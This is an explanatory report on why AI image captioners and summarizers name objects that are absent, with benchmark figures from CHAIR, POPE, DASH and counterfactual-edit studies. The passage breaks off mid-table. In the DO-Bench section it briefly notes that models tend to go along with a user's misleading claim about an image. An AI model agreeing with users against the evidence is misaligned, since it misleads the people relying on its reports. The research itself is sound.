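# How learned associations put invented details into AI captions, summaries and agent reports

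## What does it mean for a report to contain a detail supplied by association?

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. People use these models to caption photographs, read scans and documents, and steer robots, and they treat the resulting text as an account of what the image contains. Sometimes the text mentions something that is absent from the image but usually accompanies what is there. Language models can make the same mistake when they summarize a document. So can AI agents, which act through software or machines, when they describe what they observed. The mistake is easiest to see with photographs.

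Two captioning systems of the late 2010s, TopDown and Neural Baby Talk, both described a photograph of a kitchen with no sink as "A kitchen with a stove and a sink." *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives this as an example of object hallucination, which means naming an object that is not in the image. The paper reports that the word "kitchen" often came before an invented sink, much as "laying" came before an invented bed. Captions also tended to include an invented laptop when the picture showed a cat.

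### Where the word "sink" comes from

A vision-language model usually has two parts. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, and a language decoder takes those features together with the user's prompt and writes the text, one word (or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the decoder gives every candidate for the next word a raw score, called a logit. A standard function, the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities:

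P(word) = exp(logit of that word) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all candidates

The model picks a word from this distribution, adds it to the sentence and repeats the process. The equations in *First Logit Boosting* (2026) show that the probability of each word depends on the image, the prompt and all the words already written. So once the caption reads "A kitchen with a stove and a", those words make "sink" more likely, whether or not the photograph shows one.

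A model's language prior is what it would predict from the text alone. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) measure it in *NoLan* by running a model with the image and again without it. Subtracting the second set of logits from the first gives the image's contribution.

The prior can determine the chosen word even when the image shifts the probabilities in the right direction. As an invented example, suppose there are only three candidates, with logits of 4 for "sink", 2 for "table" and 1 for "window" before the image is considered. The softmax gives "sink" a probability of 84%. The photograph shows a window and no sink, so suppose it lowers the logit for "sink" by 1.5 and raises the logit for "window" by 1. The probability of "sink" drops to 45%, but it is still the most likely word.

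LLaVA-1.5-13B produced the word "seven" when given a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, and Ren and colleagues got the same word from it without any picture. To separate the influence of the image from that of language, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. For a picture of a meal, the image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The language model predicted "fork", "spoon" and "bowl" as candidates for the caption's last word. The captioning system wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", although the picture contained no fork.

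*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested eleven open models on pictures that defy expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of the expected parrot. The models answered according to the image in 64 to 82% of these conflicts. Blurring the picture made the expected answer more likely, and so did a stronger prior. Blurring had the same effect on three commercial models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. But in the open models, clarity and prior strength together accounted for only 3 to 10% of the variation between individual cases, so they are a poor guide to which pictures a model will get wrong.

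Models acquire the prior by learning co-occurrence, meaning how often objects, words or facts appear together in the training data, and co-occurrence is usually good evidence. A gray smudge under a tap, next to a stove, probably is a sink. A person looking at the same blurry photograph would reason the same way and would usually be right. Ren and colleagues, whose method suppresses language priors, still describe them as generally beneficial for understanding context. The prior becomes a problem when the whole counter is in plain view and has no sink. What kitchens usually contain is then irrelevant, and the link between "kitchen" and "sink" has become a spurious correlation, but it still affects the model's scores.

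An associative confabulation is a false detail that a model supplies because the detail usually accompanies something in the input. Checking that the detail is false is easier than checking that association caused it. If a caption mentions a sink, anyone can look at the photograph and see that there isn't one, but this doesn't show why the model mentioned it.

### Other ways to get a sink

Misperception is the most obvious alternative explanation. A model that calls a scooter a motorcycle has put a real object in a similar but wrong category. In the kitchen, it could have misidentified a steel tray or an open dishwasher in the same way. Rohrbach and colleagues treat visual misclassification and over-reliance on language priors as the two leading explanations for object hallucination.

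Classifying errors by type is useful, but it doesn't show which ones association caused. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of erroneous image descriptions in which annotators mark "invention" (the thing is not in the image) separately from "mischaracterization" (the thing is there but described wrongly). If a model calls the pirate's eagle a parrot, the label should be mischaracterization because the bird is present, though the likely cause is the association between pirates and parrots. The categories can also be hard to apply. One question in the dataset asks what a black sheep is doing, and the model MiniCPM-V answered that it was grazing, with its head down toward the grass. The item's preliminary label was mischaracterization, but all three annotators marked invention, each over a different stretch of the text. People expect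 sheep to graze, but the annotation doesn't establish that this is why the model wrote it.

Outdated knowledge produces a different kind of falsehood. A model may name a minister who left office after its training data ended, a detail that was once true. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) gives such knowledge cut-offs as one case of a broader cause, which is that the training data lack the necessary information.

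An invented detail can also be a plain guess. If a license plate is too blurred to read and no answer has much support, the random draw from the model's probability distribution determines the answer, and ten runs may well give ten different plates. Details supplied by association should vary less, since the association favors the same wrong answer each time.

Deliberate deception requires much more than any of these. Something in the system would have to represent that the kitchen has no sink, and the caption would have to serve the purpose of making a reader think otherwise. The word "sink" can appear without either. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024), in its discussion of confabulation, quotes a long-standing psychiatric phrase for the human counterpart, "honest lying", in which the patient has a false memory and takes it to be true. Whether a captioning model takes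 anything to be true is a hard question, but the comparison applies here only in that neither the patient nor the model aims to mislead.

All five causes can produce the same sentence. "A kitchen with a stove and a sink" reads the same whether the model misidentified a dishwasher, followed the word "kitchen" or drew an unlikely word by chance. Vankadaru and DuTell use their pirate example to point out that the answer is fluent whether or not the model used the image, so the user cannot tell which happened. To find the cause, someone has to run the model again with something changed, such as a reworded question, an edited picture or no picture.

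### The word that was never on the list

People make a similar mistake, and psychologists can reliably induce it. They most often explain it by spreading activation, the theory that memory is a network of linked concepts and that thinking of one concept passes some activation along its links to related ones. The theory explains why people recognize the word "doctor" faster after "nurse" than after "carrot". Someone who is thinking of vehicles and hears "red" is likely to come up with "fire engine", while someone thinking of fruit would say "cherries".

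ACT-R, a computational model of human memory, puts the idea into a formula, which Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, set out as follows:

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ Wⱼ Sⱼᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the activation of memory i, and Bᵢ is its baseline before any cue. Each cue j has a weight Wⱼ and a link of strength Sⱼᵢ to the memory. The weights add up to a fixed total, so the sum is largest when all the cues point to the same memory. A cue with many links also adds less activation to each linked memory. For example, "bed" alone could lead to pillows, breakfast or furniture shops, but together with "rest", "tired" and "dream" it leads to "sleep".

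The Deese–Roediger–McDermott experiment tests this situation. In 1959, James Deese read lists of 12 words to 50 undergraduates. Every word on a list was an associate of one word he left out, now known as the critical lure. With some lists, as many as 44% of the students recalled the lure anyway. The direction of the association mattered. Students could recall "man" after hearing a list that contained "short", but they did not recall "short" after hearing one that contained "man".

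The work attracted little notice until Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, repeated it with the six lists that had worked best. They read each list aloud to a class and asked the students to write down every word they could remember. The students recalled the missing word 40% of the time. On a later recognition test, which mixed 12 studied words with 30 unstudied ones, most were confident that the missing words had been on the lists. A second experiment used more lists, each with 15 words, and students recalled the missing words slightly more often than the words they had heard. They were also asked whether they could relive hearing each word they recognized or merely knew that it had been there. They reported reliving 72% of the missing words they wrongly recognized.

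False recognition does not seem to require conscious reflection. In *Creating False Memories of Words With or Without Recognition of List Items*, people saw related words for between two seconds and 20 milliseconds each, and they falsely recognized the lures at every speed. An alternative to the spreading activation explanation is that people may think of "sleep" while they listen and later mistake their own thought for something they heard, which psychologists call a source-monitoring error. This explanation is arguably the closer analogy to a caption, because nothing in the finished sentence shows which words came from the image and which came from the prior.

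Researchers have given the word-list test to language models, and the results only weakly resemble those from people, who accept about 70% of the lures on the same lists. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4% of the lures, against 5.3% of other words that were not on the lists. Two small open models, from the Mistral and Llama families, rejected every lure. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with 30 variants of the prompt. The 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 accepted about 20% of the lures and none of the unrelated words, which is a weaker form of the human pattern. The smallest Qwen2 model got about a third of both kinds wrong, so it was inaccurate in general rather than misled by the lures. The three largest models accepted 1% of the lures or fewer.

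This is because the word list stays in the model's input throughout the test, so the model can check each question against it, while a student has to rely on memory. A captioning model is somewhere in between. It has the image in its input, but as visual features rather than a list of objects in which it could look for the word "sink". A good score on the word lists is therefore only weak evidence that a model won't add invented objects to its captions.

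In an experiment closer to this mechanism, Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 long lists of made-up objects and their locations, then asked about false pairs that matched an object from the list with the wrong location from the list. The model accepted 17% of the false pairs when each item was paired with one other in the list, and 53% when each was paired with 20. It still recognized nearly all the true pairs, so it had not lost the facts, but it had begun to accept false pairs because their parts were familiar. However, these associations were formed within a single prompt, while the sink in the kitchen example comes from associations formed in training.

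The human experiments show that a store of associations can generate a specific false item, and that the person reporting it can be sincere and sure of it. They do not show that language models remember or experience anything, or that models make these errors as often as people do. Cao and colleagues use ACT-R's concept of activation to motivate a way of scoring the models' answers, but they say they do not assume the two quantities work alike internally.

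### Hallucination, confabulation and the source

The psychological term "hallucination" can be confusing because its meaning varies between fields. In psychology, a hallucination is a perception that feels real but has no external cause. Computer vision researchers first used the word approvingly, for systems that fill in the missing detail of a low-resolution image. In work on text generation, it came to mean a fault. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition: generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source.

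Some writers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination". Confabulation is the clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) argues that the word does not imply that a model has sensory experiences and that it signals the absence of malice. It also acknowledges that researchers commonly use the two words interchangeably.

Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They propose a stricter vocabulary, in which an error is a confabulation if the model stays confidently wrong however the question is rephrased, and a "semantic illusion" if some rewording recovers the right answer. The second term comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, to which people answer "two" even when they know it was Noah.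 They list misleading associations in a prompt's wording as one source of semantic illusions, so an associative confabulation may well not count as a confabulation under their definition. This report uses "confabulation" only in the core clinical sense of filling a gap without intent to deceive, whether or not a different question would have fixed the error.

Errors also differ in how they relate to the source. Ji and colleagues call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. In one of their examples, a database entry gives a hotel's name, the Pickwick, and a moderate price range. Putting the hotel in a high price range is an intrinsic error, while putting it in San Diego is an extrinsic one, because the entry doesn't include a location and San Diego might be correct. They therefore distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement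 with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world.

Associations make the second kind of error especially easy to miss because the details they supply are often true. If the photograph shows the whole kitchen and there is no sink, a caption that mentions one contradicts the picture. If the photograph shows only the corner with the stove, there may be a sink outside the frame, so the caption could be true of the kitchen and still claim something the picture does not show. Mickus and colleagues told their annotators to mark such unverifiable claims as hallucinations too, but to leave expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like" unmarked.

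## How are invented objects counted, and do they follow co-occurrence?

Comparing models means checking thousands of captions against photographs, so researchers use a program, which needs a list of what each photograph contains. Most researchers use MSCOCO, a collection of more than 300,000 everyday photographs in which annotators labeled objects of 80 types, such as people, cars, chairs and sinks.

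### Counting inventions in captions

The standard measure is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in their 2018 study. It has one version for objects and one for captions:

CHAIRᵢ = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with an invented object ÷ all captions

Neural Baby Talk described one photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." The photograph had no bench. The caption mentions three objects (a person, a phone and a bench), so its CHAIRᵢ is 1/3. TopDown's caption for the same photograph mentioned only the woman and the phone. For the two captions together, CHAIRᵢ is 1/5 and CHAIRₛ is 1/2.

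Older measures can miss invented objects. CIDEr, which compares a caption's wording with captions that people wrote, gave a caption with an invented bench a score of 0.87 and the correct caption 0.54. The captioning model TopDown named an absent object in 8.4% of its captions after standard training and in 13.6% after training that used CIDEr as the target.

The program behind CHAIR matches words to objects, so "player" counts as a person and "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog. It treats an object as present if the annotators labeled it or if a human-written caption mentions it. Both sources are necessary because people say "table" for coffee tables, which have no label of their own in MSCOCO, and leave many visible objects out of their captions. The program ignores anything outside the 80 object types, so a caption could invent a lamp without affecting its score.

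Between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions from the systems of that time named an absent object. In another version of the data, the pairs of objects in the test captions never appeared together in the training captions. On this version, TopDown's share rose from 8.4% to 11.3%, and that of a simpler system called FC rose from 15.4% to 21.3%. Neural Baby Talk's fell from 7.4% to 6.2%, but its object detector had been trained on the test photographs, so the comparison is unfair. The other systems' shares may have risen because they relied on familiar pairs, or because unfamiliar scenes were harder for them to recognize.

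Furniture made up 20 to 50% of the invented objects, and nearly every system invented dining tables more often than anything else. The words "sitting" and "top" often came just before an invented table, and "kitchen" often came before an invented sink. Some invented objects were paired with something in the picture instead of a preceding word, such as a laptop with a real cat. Rohrbach and colleagues don't report how often the systems invented laptops when there was no cat, so these pairs only illustrate the pattern.

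Their comparison with a text-only model is better evidence. When they removed components of TopDown one at a time, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 10.8% to as much as 25.7%. The versions that invented more tended to choose words that the text-only model also ranked highly, while the errors of the better versions looked more like those of a model given only the image. FC shifted in the same way during training. Its early errors resembled the text-only model's and its later ones resembled the image model's, apparently because it learned how captions usually go before it learned to use the image.

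One invented object can also lead to others. When the researchers blocked TopDown from naming absent objects and compared the results with its normal captions, the words after an invented object differed 47.3% of the time. Some of those differences were harmless changes in phrasing, but an invented cat could lead to an invented chair, and an invented dog to an invented frisbee.

CHAIR became harder to interpret once models started writing paragraphs. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave five newer models two instructions with almost the same meaning. LLaVA invented an object in 32.7% of its captions when asked for "a short caption" and in 62.7% when asked for "a brief description". mPLUG-Owl's rate rose from 25.4% to 76.8% as its average length grew from 36 words to 99. InstructBLIP stayed below 4% with both instructions,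 but it never averaged more than nine words. Longer descriptions offer more opportunities for error, so a model can get a good CHAIRₛ by writing very little.

AMBER, a more recent test with 1,004 images and 337 types of object, compensates for this by also reporting what share of the annotated objects the description covers. Another of its measures, Cog, relates more closely to association. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) explains that Cog measures how often a model mentions objects that annotators listed as plausible for the scene but absent from it.

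### Asking about one object at a time

To get around the problems with captions, Li and colleagues turned the test into yes/no questions, such as "Is there a car in the image?" They called it POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). The usual version has 500 MSCOCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. There are three sets, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

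- Random: any three absent objects.
- Popular: the three absent objects that appear most often in the whole collection.
- Adversarial: the three absent objects that most often accompany the objects in the photograph.

For a kitchen with an oven and a refrigerator but no sink, the adversarial set would probably include a question about the sink. If models follow co-occurrence, they should do worst on this set, and they did. The published accuracy figures imply that InstructBLIP wrongly answered yes for 16% of the absent objects in the random set, 31% in the popular set and 45% in the adversarial set. For MiniGPT-4, the rates were 27%, 46% and 50%.

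The other three models, including LLaVA, said yes to at least 95% of all questions, whether or not the object was there, so their results contain almost no information about association. Li and colleagues also argue that POPE is less sensitive to wording than CHAIR because LLaVA's score hardly changed across four phrasings of the question. The score was F1, which combines the share of yes answers that are correct with the share of present objects that the model finds. A model that always says yes gets an F1 of 66.7 however the question is worded, and LLaVA's four scores were all between 66.7 and 68.7. The stable scores may show only that LLaVA kept saying yes under all four phrasings.

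They also checked whether the answers agree with what models write. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects to which it had answered no, and MiniGPT-4's mentioned 5 of 1,445. This is good evidence that a model which answers no to an object will rarely mention it in a caption. But a model that wrongly says yes when asked about a sink might not mention one in a caption, where no question has supplied the word. POPE measures whether a model rejects a false suggestion, while CHAIR counts the false objects a model brings up unprompted, which matter more to someone reading an automatic caption. Researchers still use POPE widely, including in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), which runs it on photographs from three collections.

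### Common objects or common companions?

A model that adds a chair to a photograph of a table may be following the link between tables and chairs. But chairs are common in all kinds of photographs, so it may just be using a common word. Li and colleagues tried to measure both effects with a hit ratio. For each photograph it takes the share of invented objects that are on a list of ten, and it then averages the shares:

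hit ratio = average of (invented objects on the list ÷ all invented objects)

With the ten most frequent objects in MSCOCO, the ratio was between 0.42 and 0.55 for the four models they analyzed. They then took only photographs that contained a dining table and used the ten objects that most often appear with dining tables, which gave 0.56 to 0.66. The same procedure gave 0.52 to 0.59 for chairs and 0.60 to 0.76 for cars.

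If models invented all 80 types equally often, a list of ten would cover about 12.5% of the inventions, so frequency alone accounts for much of the coverage. Within each model, the lists of companions cover a further 5 to 23 percentage points, a noticeable addition but smaller than the effect of frequency.

Even this comparison is rough. The lists overlap, since an object that is common everywhere will also often appear with tables. The ratios also come from different sets of photographs, because the frequency list applies to all of them and the companion list only to those with a table (or a chair, or a car). A fair test would apply both lists to the same photographs. Trucks and buses also often appear near cars and are easy to confuse with them, which may partly explain why the ratios for cars are the highest.

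Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, scored whole captions instead. Their co-occurrence score starts from the link between an invented object a and another object b in the same caption:

link(a, b) = |S(a) ∩ S(b)| ÷ (|S(a)| + |S(b)|)

S(a) is the set of descriptions that mention a, and the numerator is the number of descriptions that mention both objects. If 100 descriptions mention a sink, 150 mention an oven and 50 mention both, the link is 50 ÷ 250, or 0.2. The highest possible value is 0.5, for two objects that always appear together. A caption's score is the sum of the links between each invented object and every other object in the caption.

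MiniGPT-4 described 5,000 MSCOCO photographs for this study, and the captions with invented objects tended to have higher scores than those without. The score is poorly suited to showing that co-occurrence drives hallucination, though people often cite this result as evidence for it. The formula adds up links only for invented objects, so taken literally it gives every caption without one a score of zero. The sum also grows with the number of objects mentioned, and long captions contain more invented objects anyway. Comparing the average link of the invented objects with that of the correctly named ones would be more informative.

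The paper also includes a theorem that less co-occurrence in the training data leads to fewer errors in a simplified model with two objects. The proof doesn't seem to support it, because the error in the printed formula falls as the share of co-occurring examples rises.

Zhou and colleagues also found that invented objects were more common late in a description and among words the model gave a low probability. They then trained a second model, LURE, to correct captions, partly by showing it captions to which GPT-3.5 had added objects likely to appear alongside the real ones. LURE reduced the share of MiniGPT-4's captions with an invented object from 26.8% to 19.7%. Without the co-occurrence part of the method, the share was 22.6%, but invented objects made up 4.9% of all objects mentioned with or without that part. This modestly supports the idea that co-occurrence is a distinct source of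 error.

### Mistakes in the answer key

POPE takes its answers from the MSCOCO labels, and some of those are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel all 500 photographs. Of the original yes answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were debatable. For example, a scooter counted as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Of the original no answers, only 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were debatable. The original annotators had overlooked people behind glass and a thin strip of carrot in a coleslaw. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, removed the debatable ones and scored 17 open models again. The table shows how many times some of these models answered yes when the object was absent.

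| Model and labels | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, original | 48 of 1,500 (3.2%) | 218 of 1,500 (14.5%) | 346 of 1,500 (23.1%) |
| InternVL2.5-8B, corrected | 101 of 1,615 (6.3%) | 205 of 1,534 (13.4%) | 302 of 1,497 (20.2%) |
| PaliGemma2-3B, corrected | 29 of 1,615 (1.8%) | 47 of 1,534 (3.1%) | 57 of 1,497 (3.8%) |
| InternVL2.5-78B, corrected | 33 of 1,615 (2.0%) | 62 of 1,534 (4.0%) | 85 of 1,497 (5.7%) |
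| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, corrected | 177 of 1,615 (11.0%) | 315 of 1,534 (20.5%) | 464 of 1,497 (31.0%) |

All 17 models did worse on the popular set than on the random one, and worse again on the adversarial set. The further drop on the adversarial set is the best evidence in these studies that co-occurrence has an effect beyond that of frequency. For each photograph, the popular set uses the three most frequent absent objects, so the objects in the adversarial set cannot be more frequent on average, yet models answered yes to them more often. The effect ranged from less than 1 percentage point for PaliGemma2-3B to more than 10 for InternVL2.5-26B-MPO.

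However, this doesn't rule out misperception. Objects that often appear with those in the scene are also more likely than others to look like something in it, as a spoon looks like a fork. To separate the two explanations, researchers edit a photograph so that only one object changes.

The corrected count for the random set shows how much misperception can matter. InternVL2.5-8B's errors there more than doubled, from 48 to 101, because the correction changed the correct answer from yes to no on about 140 questions. At least 53 of the 101 errors come from those questions, most of which concern a similar or related object, like the scooter. More than half of the errors in that set therefore probably have little to do with which objects usually appear together. The same 140 or so questions are in all three sets, so they raise all three counts but don't explain the differences between them.

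Labeling errors also matter more as models get better, because a good model makes few real mistakes on POPE, so a larger share of its apparent mistakes are cases in which it was right. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) examined 137 POPE questions on which the model PaliGemma had supposedly invented an object. The object was there in 25.5% of them, and another 22.6% were debatable. Many models now get more than 90% right on both present and absent objects, so their scores are close and correcting the labels can change their ranking substantially. InternVL2.5-26B had the best average F1 of the 17 models on the original labels but came tenth on the corrected ones.

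POPE shares this problem with other vision-language datasets. *DatBench* (DatologyAI, 2026) reports that up to 42% of the examples in some datasets have wrong or ambiguous labels. In some tests, models can answer up to 70% of the questions without the image.

### Harder tests and newer models

Augustin and colleagues made a harder test by searching for photographs that mislead models. For each of 380 types of object, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. The researchers then searched a very large collection of web images for matching pictures, and kept those in which an object detector found no sign of the object but the vision-language model still reported it. They also checked whether similar pictures produced the same error, to exclude one-off mistakes. In a second version of the search, they started with artificial images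 optimized so that the model reported the object and the detector did not.

Many of the results fit learned association. PaliGemma answered yes to a cello when the picture showed sheet music, and yes to a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, when it showed bare mountainsides. The researchers suspect that place names such as Ptarmigan Peak explain the second error, so the association may have come from text rather than pictures of the bird. Other errors are much harder to explain this way, such as when PaliGemma mistook colorful rubber boots for an apple and baobab trees for sausages. The second version of the search, which could move away from the language model's guesses, found about 222,000 misleading pictures for PaliGemma, compared with 99,000 for the first, which suggests that familiar pairings of objects are only part of the problem.

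The study also found more misleading pictures for rare objects than for common ones, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. I think the difference between the two tasks explains most of the conflict.

A captioning model rarely mentions a ptarmigan unprompted, but a yes/no question names the bird. The model was also trained on fewer examples of rare objects, so it has less basis for answering no.

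The researchers used these pictures to build a benchmark called DASH-B. It contains 1,341 pictures in which two people confirmed that an object was absent, covering 70 types of object, and a similar number in which the object was present. When the object was absent, InternVL2.5-8B correctly answered "no" only 47.2% of the time, and the larger InternVL2.5-78B did so 50.3% of the time. GPT-4o-mini did best, with 77.0%. PaliGemma2-3B, which has a near-perfect score on POPE, got 40.9%. The researchers selected pictures that had already misled two other strong models, so these results don't give error rates for ordinary photographs. They do show that a model can score high on POPE and still make many errors that POPE doesn't detect.

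For commercial models from 2026, the closest test is by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*. They generated 124 scenes, edited a typical object out of each and asked whether it was there. The published precision and recall imply the following numbers of wrong yes answers:

| Model | Wrong yes answers about expected but absent objects |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15 of 372 (4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 of 372 (8%) |
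| Gemini 3 Flash | 72 of 372 (19%) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 307 of 496 (62%) |

The design calls for 496 such questions per model, but the totals for the three commercial models are consistent with only 372. Most of the questions also began with a misleading statement, ranging from a suspicion to a claim of certainty, so the rates reflect both association and a tendency to go along with the user. A low rate also doesn't always indicate good vision. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly answered yes to only 11 of 496 questions, but it recognized just 44% of the objects that were present.

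Two other tests from August 2026 suggest that the problem remains in fairly recent models. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists what appear to be error rates of 14.5% for GPT-5.2 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro on the existence of objects. Fuzzing means searching automatically for inputs that make a system fail, so these rates too are probably higher than in ordinary use. In *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), which uses several images at once, 29 models averaged 36.1% accuracy, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 64.4% and GPT-5 at 63.1%. Mistakes other than inventions, such as overlooking an object, also lower accuracy.

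No comparable rate seems to be available for the strongest public models of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Developers' system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks, don't easily supply one. Anthropic writes in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that hallucination is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but this refers to hallucination in general and can't be converted into a rate for objects in images. The newer models may well invent fewer objects than GPT-5.2 did, but it is unknown how many fewer, or whether the remaining ones still follow co-occurrence.

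## Does co-occurrence cause the inventions, or do other faults explain them?

The higher error rates for expected objects are only a correlation, and part of the correlation could exist because those objects resemble something in the scene. Labeling mistakes can also add to it. An annotator who overlooks a sink will usually do so in a kitchen, and a model that correctly reports the sink is then marked wrong.

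Correlations have misled researchers in this field before. Captioning models seemed to give the image a different amount of attention (the weight a model puts on each part of its input) when naming invented objects than when naming real ones. *HaloProbe* (2026) found that most of the difference was explained by whether the caption had already mentioned the object. Invented objects are more likely to be first mentions, and the gap largely disappeared when only first mentions were compared.

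A better test is to edit a single object in a picture and compare the model's answers before and after. Researchers call the edited picture a counterfactual image.

### Replacing one companion

*Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a causal diagram with four variables: the image X, the question Q, the model's answer Y and the co-occurrence pattern C in the training data. Arrows run from X and Q to Y, since the answer should depend on the image and the question. Arrows also run from C to X, because photographs of kitchens tend to contain sinks, and from C to Y, because the model has learned the pattern and can use it as a shortcut. The path X ← C → Y lets the answer match the image even if the model hasn't looked for the object.

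Editing the image removes the arrow from C to X, since an editor now decides what the picture contains. The arrow from C to Y remains because the model still has its associations, and the edit removes only one of the things that trigger them.

The researchers made 1,387 edited images from 757 MSCOCO photographs. For each object they planned to replace, they chose another object in the photograph that often appears with it, then listed the objects that least often appear with that second object. Google's Gemini model picked the replacement that would best fit the space, an image generator painted it in, and people discarded the poor results.

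Suppose the photograph shows an oven and a refrigerator but no sink, and the edit turns the oven into a surfboard. The benchmark then has three measures:

- Contextual object accuracy change: how much accuracy falls on the object that stayed (the refrigerator).
- Absent object accuracy change: how much accuracy rises on missing objects that usually accompany the replaced one (the sink).
- Counterfactual object hallucination rate: how often the model fails to recognize the new object (the surfboard). Despite the name, this counts omissions.

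The sink question is the one that bears on invented objects. If the oven was prompting the model to report a sink, replacing the oven should produce fewer wrong yes answers. The published accuracies imply the following rates:

| Model | Wrong yes, original | Wrong yes, edited | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24.8% | 14.6% | 41% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 27.6% | 20.5% | 26% |
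| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.4% | 1.9% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 9.0% | 7.5% | 17% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 21.9% | 19.1% | 13% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 18.9% | 17.8% | 6% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 6.3% | 6.0% | 5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 5.2% | 5.0% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.6% | 12.3% | 2% |

All nine models improved, by 0.2 to 10.2 percentage points, but six of them improved by 1.5 points or less. There were 2,774 of these questions for each version of the images, so a change of 0.2 points is about six answers and could easily be chance. The improvements for Kimi-VL and InternVL2.5 are too large to easily be chance.

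These figures probably understate the total effect of association, because a kitchen with a surfboard in place of its oven still has a refrigerator and cabinets that suggest a sink. But they may also overstate it, because every model became less accurate on the objects that stayed, by 1.8 to 8.1 points. If an odd picture makes a model less likely to answer yes to any question, the model will miss more refrigerators and invent fewer sinks, and both results will look like the effect of a broken association.

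The same problem affects Xu and colleagues' suggestion that newer models may be more prone to spurious correlations. They point to Qwen2.5-VL, which missed 27.3% of the inserted objects, while the older LLaVA-NeXT missed 6.8%. But Qwen2.5-VL also missed 30% of the ordinary companions in the unedited photographs, against 9.1% for LLaVA-NeXT, so it often answers "no" whether or not the object belongs in the scene.

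### Could the editing itself explain the results?

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the image generator can leave unnatural borders or damage neighboring objects. They also enlarged each edited area beyond the outline of the original object, so the new surfboard might cover part of the refrigerator. Accuracy on the refrigerator would then fall for reasons unrelated to ovens. They used an automatic image-text matching score to check that the painted region resembled the new object, but the score doesn't test the rest of the picture.

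The study doesn't include a neutral edit, such as replacing the oven with a different oven, which would have been a useful control. If that edit changed the answers just as much, the editing itself would be responsible.

Its caption results have the same weakness. Qwen2.5-VL invented an object in 44.1% of its captions for the whole set of images and in 54.7% of its captions for the edited images. The other six open models also did worse on the edited images. Xu and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations too. The rest of the kitchen may lead a model to mention the missing oven, but the rate would also rise if the edited images were harder to interpret.

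Two other studies checked their edits more thoroughly. For DO-Bench, Wang and colleagues estimated how visible each edit was from changes in borders and lighting. Across ten models, the correlation between estimated visibility and the number of wrong yes answers ranged from −0.17 to 0.04 and was never statistically significant. They also found similar trends in a small set built from 50 real photographs. In *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked people to tell edited images from originals. After the researchers filtered out bad edits, people were right 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

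Visible artifacts are therefore unlikely to explain why models report objects that an editor has removed. They could still explain changes of only one or two points, which is what most models showed in Causal-HalBench.

### Objects in unexpected places

Association should also sometimes cause the opposite error, in which a model overlooks something that is present but unusual for the scene. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each error from GPT-4o, which missed a train in an office and reported a nonexistent ball on a baseball field.

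ORIC (Object Recognition in Incongruous Context) has 1,000 questions about objects that are present in unedited MSCOCO photographs and 1,000 about objects that are absent. To find unexpected objects, the researchers gave GPT-4o only the names of the larger objects in a photograph and had it predict whether each smaller object would be there. They kept the present objects that GPT-4o wrongly predicted would be absent. To find absent but expected objects, they paired each photograph with the most similar other one. They then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to rank the objects absent from the first photograph by how well they matched the second.

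They also tested randomly chosen objects, which gives a baseline for each kind of error:

| Model | Missed, random objects | Missed, unexpected objects | Invented, random objects | Invented, expected objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 20.4% | 14.3% | 28.4% |
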